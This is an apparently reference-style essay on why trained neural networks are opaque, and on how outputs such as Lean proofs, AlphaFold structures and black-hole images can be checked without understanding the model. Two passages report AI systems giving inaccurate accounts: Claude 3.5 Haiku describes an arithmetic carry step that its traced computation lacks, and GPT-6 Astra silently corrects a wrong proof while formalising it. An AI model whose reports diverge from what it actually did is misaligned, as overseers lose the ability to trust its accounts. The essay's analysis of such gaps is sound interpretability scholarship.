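In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence so vast that nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. He thought the human mind, through its success in astronomy, gave a faint idea of what such an intelligence could do. Boge and Grünke need a less powerful intelligence, one that can learn an algorithm's starting conditions, compute far faster than any human, and work out which errors come from the hardware and software.

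The argument is that an algorithm fixes every step a computer takes when it runs a network, so the demon could carry out all of those steps. Nothing in the process is therefore hidden from every possible knower, and the network's opacity is contingent on the limits of a particular kind of knower. One network that physicists used had five hidden layers of 300 nodes each. A signal that passes through one node in every layer can take 300⁵ routes, or about 2.4 trillion. A person who followed one route a second would need about 77,000 years to follow them all, but the demon could do it quickly.

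But carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. Boge and Grünke grant this in a footnote, though they think a demon able to study every step would have an excellent basis for understanding. They also borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand an equation when they can tell what its solutions are like without solving it. The demon never needs that ability, because it can always solve the equation. So the argument shows that the demon would know every step, but not that it would have the kind of summary people want from an explanation.

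The demon could probably find such a description by brute force, writing out every description up to some length and testing each against the network on every possible input. The nine-parameter network has only four possible inputs, so this search would quickly find "count the ones, and subtract two if both inputs are ones".

Even with unlimited speed, no algorithm can find the shortest description of every object, because some candidate descriptions are programs that never finish, and no general method can identify all such programs. The demon can avoid this problem by considering only descriptions that finish within a fixed number of steps, which excludes only descriptions that people could not use anyway.

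Boge and Grünke extend the argument to training by assuming that the demon knows the training inputs and the initial weights. The extension depends heavily on this assumption. The perceptron that saw (1, 0) first had the weights (1, 0) after one example and would still have had them after a thousand passes through the data. A demon with only the final weights could not tell how long training had lasted, and faster arithmetic would not help, because many different histories lead to the same weights. Laplace's original demon would know because it sees the whole past, but the modest demon would need a record of the training.

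Boge and Grünke also leave one kind of opacity outside the argument, model-opacity, which concerns the part of the world that makes a network's outputs successful. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for a pattern in the light that hydrogen emits, but nobody could explain it until physicists developed quantum theory decades later. A network might likewise find a real pattern that no existing theory explains. Boge and Grünke suspect that this opacity is fundamental, since no algorithm leads from a pattern to the theory behind it, though they admit that a being able to think of every possible theory would escape it. Like the gap in Fair's election rule, however, this is ignorance about the world more than about the model.

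### Could the missing knowledge be missing for everyone?

The philosopher Ramón Alvarado rejects the assumption that opacity always comes from some shortcoming of the knower. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), he groups earlier accounts by whether they attribute opacity to a lack of skill, a failure to follow good practice, or human nature itself. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from these limits and does not respond to efforts to overcome them. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

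One way to test this claim is to ask whether a more capable analyst would understand the model any better. They would not if the network computed a function with no short description. A function that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer can be written as a table with 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576. There are far more such tables than short descriptions, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten binary digits shorter than the table itself. Almost every such function therefore has no description much shorter than its table, and no amount of intelligence would find a summary.

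By Humphreys' definition, the network is not opaque to the demon, although the opacity here seems to come from the network alone. The demon knows the whole table, and the summary it lacks does not exist. The network is opaque to a person because it has no summary and the person cannot take in a million entries without one.

Useful networks are also unlikely to lack structure entirely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define structure as compressibility, meaning that someone could describe how a system works more briefly than by listing everything it does. They argue that a network does well on new inputs to the extent that it has picked up such structure from its training data. A network trained on randomised data may memorise it, but has no pattern to generalise. This is a good reason to expect some regularity inside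 a successful network, but even the shortest description of it may be too long for a person to hold in mind. A summary a thousand times shorter than a list of a trillion parameters would still have a billion parts.

The lost training record is a better example for Alvarado's view. When many orders of the training examples would have produced the same parameters, even a more skilled analyst could not tell from the file alone which order was used. This limit is a fact about the file, although the people who chose not to keep the record are responsible for it.

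### The cost of searching for an explanation

Many possible knowers fall between a human analyst and a demon with unlimited computation, including AI systems that are much faster than people but still limited. Their chances of explaining a network depend on how quickly the work of finding an explanation grows with the network's size.

Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit in a network with six hidden neurons. GPT-2 small, the model Mahale studied, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. If each of these 156 parts can be in or out of a circuit, there are 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶. A computer testing a billion billion circuits per second would need about 200 billion times the age of the universe to test them all.

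A large number of options does not prove that a problem is hard, because a good search method does not try them all. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a stronger reason to think that some questions about a network are hard. When inputs are 0 or 1, a node that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is an "and", and a node that computes 1 − x is a "not". Together they can express any logical formula. Asking whether a node in such a network is active on any input is therefore the same as asking whether a logical formula can ever be true. Nobody has found a method that answers this quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

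Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham applied this kind of analysis to circuit discovery. They proved that many versions of the search are intractable in multilayer perceptrons, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

Such results are about the worst case. Training may well produce networks that are easier to analyse than the hardest ones a mathematician can construct, just as ordinary software solves many long logical formulas every day. Narrower questions can also be easy to answer. For example, a couple of runs are enough to find out whether a node matters for one particular input, though finding out whether it matters for any input may take impractically long.

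By Boge and Grünke's definition, all of this opacity is contingent, because their demon could finish the search. But "contingent" then covers both facts a student could learn in an afternoon and facts no computer in the physical universe could work out. Blaming human weakness for our ignorance of the second kind seems misleading, because the difficulty follows from the network and the question, and would hold for any knower with finite computing resources.

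According to a June 2026 post on Crooked Timber, a process is opaque in Humphreys' sense when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps of the process in time. The post sets aside whether this comes from features of physical reality or from a judgement about costs and benefits. Trained models can be opaque for either reason. An intractable search is close to a physical limit, while training logs are often missing because somebody decided that storing them was not worth the money.

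### What nobody can know from the data

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, asks who lacks knowledge of a system and whether they could get it. He calls opacity "shallow" when, for example, a bank could find out why its system rejected a customer but does not tell her. Opacity is "standard" when the experts also cannot say why a neural network gave its output, and "deep" when even the best experts could not find out.

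His argument for deep opacity is about privacy. Suppose a hospital releases patient records without names, but with nationalities, and only one patient comes from Iceland. That patient's record is harmless until someone combines it with a list of the town's residents. An expert can say what a given method will reveal about a given set of data, but not what future methods will reveal or what other data people will combine with it. So she cannot promise that the records are anonymous, and a patient cannot give informed consent to their release.

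An analyst who finds no feature for ethnicity in a lending model knows only that her method did not find one, and another method might find one.

Müller's claim is too strong if it means that no promise about future methods is ever possible, and his own discussion contains a counterexample. Each person in a survey tosses a coin, then answers a yes-or-no question truthfully on heads and at random on tails. People whose true answer is yes will report yes 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no will do so 25% of the time. A reported yes therefore triples the odds that the true answer is yes, so an analyst who started with a 10% estimate should raise it to 25%. No future method can get more out of that one report. Researchers can still learn about the whole population, because if 40% report yes, about 30% would truthfully say yes.

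The survey is also the clearest case of opacity that does not depend on the knower. Given only the reports, Laplace's modest demon would be as uncertain about any one person as a student with a calculator, because only the coin toss could settle the matter and nobody recorded it. A neural network is different because its file contains every number that determines its outputs.

### The analyst's question and purpose

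Even with all the information available, a person has to decide which of it matters. In 1950 the economist Bill Phillips described a machine that modelled a national economy with water running through tubes and valves. Its parts stand for parts of the economy, so a student who turns a valve can watch what happens to the flows it controls. A neural network trained to forecast the same economy has no part that anyone designed to stand for saving or taxes. That may not matter to a finance ministry that only wants the forecast. But an economist who wants to learn how saving affects income will find the network nearly useless, even if she can follow its arithmetic.

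On this view, a model's transparency depends mainly on what people use it for and much less on its computational properties. Similarly, Boge and Grünke count information as relevant if it helps justify accepting an output for some purpose or gives insight into how the input led to that output, so the details of the code may be irrelevant.

Müller credits the philosopher Carlos Zednik with stressing that opacity depends on the person. Zednik uses David Marr's levels of analysis to separate the questions people ask about a system: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry that out. A borrower might ask whether a higher income would have got her the loan. The bank can answer by changing the income and running the model again, without knowing which nodes are involved. An engineer who needs to repair the model has to know about the nodes. The bank can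 therefore answer the borrower's question even if the model remains opaque to the engineer.

A person's purpose determines which gaps in their knowledge of a model matter, but having a purpose doesn't fill those gaps. If a bank has deleted a model's training data and a regulator asks which records caused a bias, her question is legitimate, but nobody can answer it. A model's opacity depends on what a person asks as well as on what the model and its records contain.

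### Do analysts find their own concepts?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations are "theory-laden", meaning they depend on the concepts and assumptions the analyst starts with. Analysts who use a sparse autoencoder have already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once, even though the method may seem to rely only on the data. Their choice of autoencoder adds further assumptions. Choosing one that keeps only the strongest features means assuming that weak features do not matter much. If three features have strengths of 5, 3 and 0.4 and the autoencoder keeps two, it drops the third, even if that feature marks the word "not" and reverses the meaning of the sentence.

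They also call explanations "value-laden", because their quality depends on what people want to do with them. An engineer who wants a chatbot to be a little more polite can work with a rough account of its behaviour. Someone who has to guarantee that a system will never release a drug overdose needs an account that covers the rare cases too. The two can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether the explanation is good enough.

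In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), Pafla, Larson and colleagues warn of what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls inscription errors, in which researchers impose their own categories on a system and then treat them as discoveries about it. Their example is Anthropic's attribution graphs. In one graph, for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's researchers grouped features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "capital". They reported that they got usable graphs for only about 35% of prompts.

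The warning is fair, but a category that people supply can still be right or wrong about the network. When Anthropic's researchers tested their labels for the sum 36 + 59, one reversal gave the answer the label predicted and another missed it by one. A label that only reflected what the researchers wanted to see could not have failed like that. Interventions help less with categories that nobody has thought of, because researchers can only test the labels they have.

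Pafla and colleagues instead think that people understand a system when they can act on it and reliably predict the result. They imagine a clinic that adds up points for a patient with chest pain: 1 for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage), 0.5 for being over 65, and −1 for a clear alternative cause. A score of 2 or more sends the patient to a cardiologist the same day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace scores 1.5, and a high troponin result raises her score to 2.5. Staff can explain the decision and say what would reverse it, because the model uses the same categories they do. A language model in the same clinic can give fluent reasons, but there is no guarantee that changing one fact will have a definite effect.

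The example shows that a model's transparency depends partly on whether its categories match those of its users. Still, if a language model's advice changes unpredictably, the clinic's engineers may need to look inside the model to find out why.

### Something for an explanation to be wrong about

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations exist in trained networks, not only in the minds of analysts. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the network's computations over learned representations that lead from input to output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's, layer by layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's report of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 fails this test, because the researchers who traced the addition found no such step in their graph.

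More than one description can match a node's values. In the nine-parameter network, node h2 could mean "both inputs are on" or "the number of inputs that are on, minus one, but never below zero". These descriptions give the same value on all four possible inputs, though they would differ if the network had a third input. An analyst will prefer one because of what she plans to do with the network or because it fits her other concepts, and neither choice is an error about the network.

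The harder possibility is that the network's steps involve concepts that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if people could not understand it even with effort and good explanations. They conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and say that mechanistic interpretability depends on this, but they offer no argument for the conjecture. It is plausible for networks that learn from human writing, since those networks have to reproduce distinctions that people make. It is less plausible for a network that learns from raw measurements of particle collisions. If alien concepts do exist, the resulting opacity would be essential for human beings, though another machine might be able to understand the concepts.

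### Does a theory of networks in general remove the opacity?

Physicists have adapted the methods they use for gases to neural networks, and some of this work may suggest that networks are not really opaque. Physicists can explain a gas's pressure without being able to follow each molecule, so perhaps nobody needs to follow each parameter to explain a network.

A simple case shows what such a theory provides. Take a network with one input x, a single hidden layer of n nodes, and the output

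y = (1/√n) · (v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x) + …)

Before training, designers usually set the weights at random. Suppose each v and w comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then y averages 0, and for a positive x its variance is x²/2. When n is large, y very nearly follows a bell curve. For x = 2 the variance is 2, so about two thirds of such networks give an output between −1.41 and 1.41. With further assumptions, similar methods can also describe networks after training.

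This theory gives designers an understanding they once lacked. For instance, it can explain why some ways of setting the initial weights work better than others. Size makes the analysis easier, because averages are more predictable in wide networks. But the theory describes a whole population of networks. If one network outputs 0.9 for x = 2 and another outputs −0.3, the theory assigns both outputs to the same bell curve and doesn't explain the difference, which comes from the networks' particular weights.

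How much this matters depends on how far the networks in the population agree. If 999 out of 1,000 networks trained the same way would reject a payment, the theory explains the rejection in roughly the way that physics explains pressure, since almost any network would have done the same. The two-weight perceptron is at the other extreme, because its training examples left the new case almost evenly split between yes and no. If training were equally likely to end anywhere in the wedge of weights that fit, a theory could correctly predict that 47% of perceptrons would say yes, but a person rejected by one of them would still not know why.

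Even when nearly all the networks agree, the theory connects the output to the training procedure, not to the steps inside one network. It can therefore reduce training-opacity for typical outputs, but it doesn't change inference-opacity. But users most want explanations for unusual cases, on which equally accurate networks disagree.

### Which sources of opacity could disappear?

The following table gives this reference's own analysis of whether each of four sources of opacity would disappear if analysts had unlimited computation, complete training records, or a different theory. A different theory here means new concepts or new standards for what counts as an explanation.

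| Source of opacity | Unlimited computation | Better records | A different theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Mostly. Analysts could trace every step and find a short summary if one exists, but people could not take in a network that has none | No. The parameter file is already complete | Sometimes. New concepts may allow a much shorter description |
| Overlapping features | Not alone. A computer can search for features only after someone defines what a feature is | No | Probably, if the new theory gives a better definition of a feature, though the search may still be long |
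| Unrecorded training history | Rarely. Many histories can lead to the same parameters | Yes, although people would still have to summarise the record | No |
| Several explanations that pass the tests | Partly. Exhaustive tests would rule out every explanation that fails somewhere | No | Partly. Stricter standards may leave one explanation, or show that several amount to the same one |

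## When can an output be checked without understanding the model?

Some of a model's opacity would remain even with faster computers, better records and new theories, but users can sometimes check an output without knowing how the model produced it. Suppose a model's output is that 4,294,967,297 equals 641 times 6,700,417. Finding those factors takes work, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, even if nobody knows how the model found them. Few outputs can be checked this easily and conclusively.

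### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long separated how someone arrives at a claim (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a network's opacity is a problem only for justification. A scientist may take an idea from a network she can't explain, as she might from a hunch, as long as she then justifies it by other means.

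One of his examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic one, a whole number called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against about 25% for guessing, so some connection probably existed. They then measured how strongly the network's loss responded to each input, which pointed to three of the geometric quantities. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a formula. The first version was wrong, because they managed to construct knots that violated it. The corrected version is a theorem about a large class of knots, the hyperbolic ones:

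|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is the same constant for every knot. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would still be true if the 78% had been a fluke.

In Duede's other example, researchers divided the Earth into small tiles and trained a network to forecast which tiles would have an aftershock within a year of a main shock. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then found three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. Duede says geophysicists can justify an improved theory by its physics and its predictions, without asking whether the network represents those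 quantities anywhere.

The separation is less complete here than with knots. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the data that suggested the theorem, but a theory of aftershocks is supported partly by how well it predicts aftershocks. If researchers test it on the earthquakes that the network learned from, a quirk of that data could both suggest the theory and seem to confirm it. They need to test it on earthquakes that weren't used to find it.

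Duede limits his argument to outputs that guide research. When the output is itself the finding, he thinks that at present only insight into the network could justify it, and he gives protein folding as an example. That seems too strong, because multiplying the two factors justifies a finding without any insight into the model. But his worry does apply to findings that nobody can test directly or has the time or money to test.

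### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematics has the best tests. Lean is a programming language in which people can write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. For example, to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, one can first rewrite the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 for these values of x, so their product is never negative. Lean breaks each of these moves into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and a proof that passes is valid even if the model failed a thousand times first.

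Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every number greater than 3 and less than 2 equals 7, because there are no such numbers. In a long formalisation, contradictory conditions may sit in definitions far apart, so a theorem that looks impressive may not apply to anything. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. They should also check that the code adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which lets Lean accept an incomplete proof.

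She also has to trust the kernel. A bug could let a false step pass, and programmers have found such bugs in proof assistants. But the kernel is small enough for specialists to examine, and they can run the same proof through an independently written checker. A mistake in the statement being proved is probably a bigger danger than a kernel bug.

Even if the statement is right and the kernel is sound, the check may not apply to the argument that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the claim about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for a Lean version. The proof used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², which give −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model's Lean code had the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The check established that the claim was true, but the original proof was still wrong.

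Something similar happened with a far longer proof, OpenAI's September 2026 solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper doesn't match the Lean version published with it. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a result by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. An input whose fourth derivative has size 1 can have a fifth derivative of size 1,000, so the Lean theorem can give a much weaker limit. The team had asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in this lemma, and it located both passages in under four minutes. This fits Duede's argument, since a reader can confirm the mismatch by comparing two inequalities.

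Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If the formal statement is right, a reader can therefore rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but not to use the paper's lemma in her own work. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't stop people from comparing one paper with its code.

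### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science, among the claimed results.

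Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, which a computer can check. If each family counts as one main result, about 156 have been formalised and about 216 have not. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. It had already written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A reader who has only an unchecked manuscript can reasonably doubt a theorem even if it is true and could not have been false.

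Errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which says the company credits its internal audit with finding the problems. Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate, because some revisions only made a hypothesis clearer and very likely no one had read most of the manuscripts carefully by then.

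Outsiders' findings since then have come from individual mathematicians rather than a systematic audit. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is worried about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more errors.

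Some manuscripts are hard to review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lee also gave one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its answer was that the result was a serious hallucination. That answer might prompt an expert to examine the result, but it comes from another opaque model, so it can't settle whether the result is correct as a Lean check could.

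Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish, along with its model's successes, the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. The failures don't matter for a formalised result, because a proof that passes formal checking is correct however many attempts came before it. But a reader who can't check an unformalised manuscript herself has to rely on how often the model's proofs are right, and she can't work that out from a selection that OpenAI made.

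At the end of October, OpenAI claimed two more results but published the argument for only one. The published result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are examining it, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. At their request, OpenAI published the text and a Lean version at once, so anyone can check them. The other result is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical framework. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is keeping that proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot check it yet.

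### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and nobody knows a general principle for working out the shape from the chain. AlphaFold, a system from DeepMind, predicts the shape. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, most of them from slow and expensive laboratory work, while AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million by 2024. Even if each archived structure were of a different protein, the archive would cover less than 0.1% as many proteins as AlphaFold.

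AlphaFold learned from published structures, so a fair test needs proteins whose structures are not yet public. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams try to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not released. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaFold's predictions of the protein's backbone in the 2020 contest had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

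AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its developers call scores above 90 very high and scores above 70 confident, and they advise against interpreting regions that score below 50. When they applied the system to human proteins in 2021, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70, including 36% above 90. About two fifths therefore fell short of the confident range, partly because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

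Experiments support the scores, though not perfectly. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with maps from X-ray crystallography. Many matched closely, but some very confident predictions were distorted or had two parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other. Roughly one in ten of the amino acids that scored above 90 was off by more than 2 ångströms. The AlphaFold version they tested also did not account for other molecules bound to the protein, which can change its shape. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

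*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out that most scientists who use the database don't test the structures. In drug discovery, for instance, researchers design molecules to fit a predicted structure and then test the molecules, which checks the structure only indirectly. A molecule that works is some evidence that the relevant part of the prediction was right, but a molecule may fail for many reasons besides an error in the prediction.

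*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- A prediction that nobody has tested is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from known theories, laws or mechanisms.
- Scientific knowledge cannot rest on principles that no human being can get at.

The paper gives up the last of these and holds that science can know something that no scientist does. The second claim looks easier to doubt. A theory is one way to get from tested cases to untested ones, and a good record in blind tests is another. But the record supports a new prediction only if the new protein resembles the ones in the tests. Laboratories solved their 170,000 structures because they could and had a reason to study them, so the structures are not a random sample. AlphaFold's record therefore supports a prediction for an unusual protein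 much less than one for a familiar protein.

### Pictures of black holes

A laboratory could test almost any one of AlphaFold's structures if somebody funded the work, but astronomers can't check a picture of a black hole this way because no sharper picture exists to compare it with. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world, and each pair samples a small part of the information that a complete image would need. Very different images fit the same data, so the software fills the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is smooth.

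Outputs are much easier to check in other parts of astronomy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a project that used an opaque classifier to look for asteroid trails in the Hubble telescope's archive. The classifier flagged 2,487 possible new trails. The scientists examined them and confirmed 1,701 (68%), rejecting the rest without needing to know how the classifier worked.

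The EHT team used several methods to make its images of the black holes in the galaxy M87 and at the centre of the Milky Way, and trusted only the features the results had in common. The team accepted the ring but treated the bright spots on it as artifacts, because they moved from one method to the next. The evidence was less uniform for the Milky Way's black hole, Sagittarius A*, whose images fell into four groups, one of which had no ring.

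The team's official images did not use machine learning, but researchers affiliated with the project have since applied a learned method called PRIMO to the M87 data. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images which fine details tend to accompany which coarse ones, and its picture is about twice as sharp as the original. The extra detail comes from the simulations, because the telescopes could not resolve it. PRIMO isn't a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder are more concerned about the simulations than about the algorithm. Its developers' tests are somewhat reassuring. PRIMO could still reconstruct black-hole images after training on random blobs, so it is less likely that PRIMO draws rings only because it was trained on them.

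The checks are not fully independent, though. PRIMO's developers scaled its simulations using a black hole mass that came partly from the 2019 image, which was made from the same observations. Measurements of nearby stars support that mass, but measurements of gas give a different one.

The simulations also have flaws, which a method trained on them could inherit. The EHT team compared its simulations of Sagittarius A* with 11 observed facts, such as the size of the source and how much its brightness varies, and none of the standard models matched them all. Six non-standard models did at first, but each failed at least one test after longer runs.

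Doboszewski and Elder think scientists can rely on an opaque method if they train it on a wide range of possibilities, keep track of its biases and first test it where other evidence exists. In new territory, they also want its results to agree with those of independent methods. Testing against other evidence matters because success inside a simulation doesn't guarantee success outside it. In cosmology, for example, one network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but networks trained on one set of simulations failed on another. Agreement between methods can also mislead, since two methods trained on the same simulations can make the same mistake.

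### Costs, and what is left to trust

| Output | What a check costs | What it settles | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalised proof | Computing time, and a specialist's reading of the statement | That theorem | The match between the statement and what people meant, the kernel and the axioms |
| Protein structure | Laboratory work on one protein | That protein, in the conditions of the experiment | For every other protein, that it resembles the tested ones |
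| Black-hole image | Several separate analyses of the same scarce data | The features that all the methods produce | That the methods do not share a mistake |

For proofs, most of the work comes before the check, in writing the formal version. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Mathematicians who did not ask for the results are left to do the remaining reading. In black-hole imaging, analysis is so slow that the EHT did not publish an image from its 2018 observations until 2024. This delay is a main reason for wanting machine learning, so requiring every slower method to be run each time would remove much of the benefit. Doboszewski and Elder suggest that once the methods have agreed, astronomers could repeat the comparison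 only when a result looks doubtful.

Understanding the model matters when a check fails. Lean identifies the step that failed. An experiment can show which part of a predicted protein is in the wrong place, though not why AlphaFold predicted that position. When no simulation matched Sagittarius A*, the EHT team could not tell whether the models lacked some physics, one of the 11 facts was mismeasured, or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder would let a well-checked learning algorithm remain opaque, but they want astronomers to make these simulations less opaque because nobody knows which part to fix.

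## How much confidence does an unchecked output deserve?

People don't check most of the outputs they act on. Doctors treat patients and banks stop payments before they can find out whether the model was right. They have to rely on the model's record in similar cases, as users of AlphaFold's untested structures do, and how much confidence that record justifies depends on how it was measured.

### Calibration

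Many models attach a confidence to each output, such as a 90% probability that a payment is fraudulent. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of 100 predictions with confidences between 70% and 80%, of which about 70 to 80 should be correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct:

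ECE = Σ (size of bin ÷ n) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 percentage points. This number depends partly on which bins the analyst chooses. If she merges the top two, the model's overconfidence in one nearly cancels its underconfidence in the other, and the ECE drops to 4 points although the model hasn't changed. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises this problem and also notes that a single wildly wrong prediction barely affects the ECE. Among 1,000 predictions, one error can move it by at most 0.1 points, however serious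 the consequences.

A calibrated model can also be useless. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Calibration is also a property of groups of predictions. If a model is 80% confident about 100 cases and right about 80 of them, the 100 might consist of 50 easy cases that it always gets right and 50 hard ones that it gets right 60% of the time. A user with a hard case should then be less confident than the model, but would know this only if they could tell the hard cases from the easy ones.

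### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees an error rate even if the model's own confidence is badly calibrated. As *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out, it uses an existing model rather than solving the prediction problem from scratch.

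The analyst first chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and a score for how badly an answer fits a case. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave that answer. She then collects n past cases that the model didn't train on, and calculates the score of the correct answer in each. For a new case, she scores every candidate answer y. The formula in *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) turns each score into a p-value:

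p(y) = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as y's) / (n + 1)

The set contains every answer whose p-value is above α.

Suppose the scores in nine past cases were 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and a new patient has a cough with three possible causes.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Score | Past scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.4 |
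| Bronchitis | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tumour | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 |

With α at 0.1, the set is pneumonia and bronchitis, and with α at 0.2, it is pneumonia alone. With α at 0.05, it contains all three diagnoses, because nine past cases can't produce a p-value below 0.1. The analyst would need more cases to rule anything out at that level.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, as when they all come at random from one population. When the correct answer's score in the new case is ranked with the scores from nine old cases, it is then equally likely to take any of the ten places. With α at 0.1, the set misses the correct answer only if that score is the highest of the ten, which happens one time in ten. This argument doesn't depend on how the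 model works, so the guarantee holds for opaque models as well as readable ones, and even for bad models, although their sets are larger.

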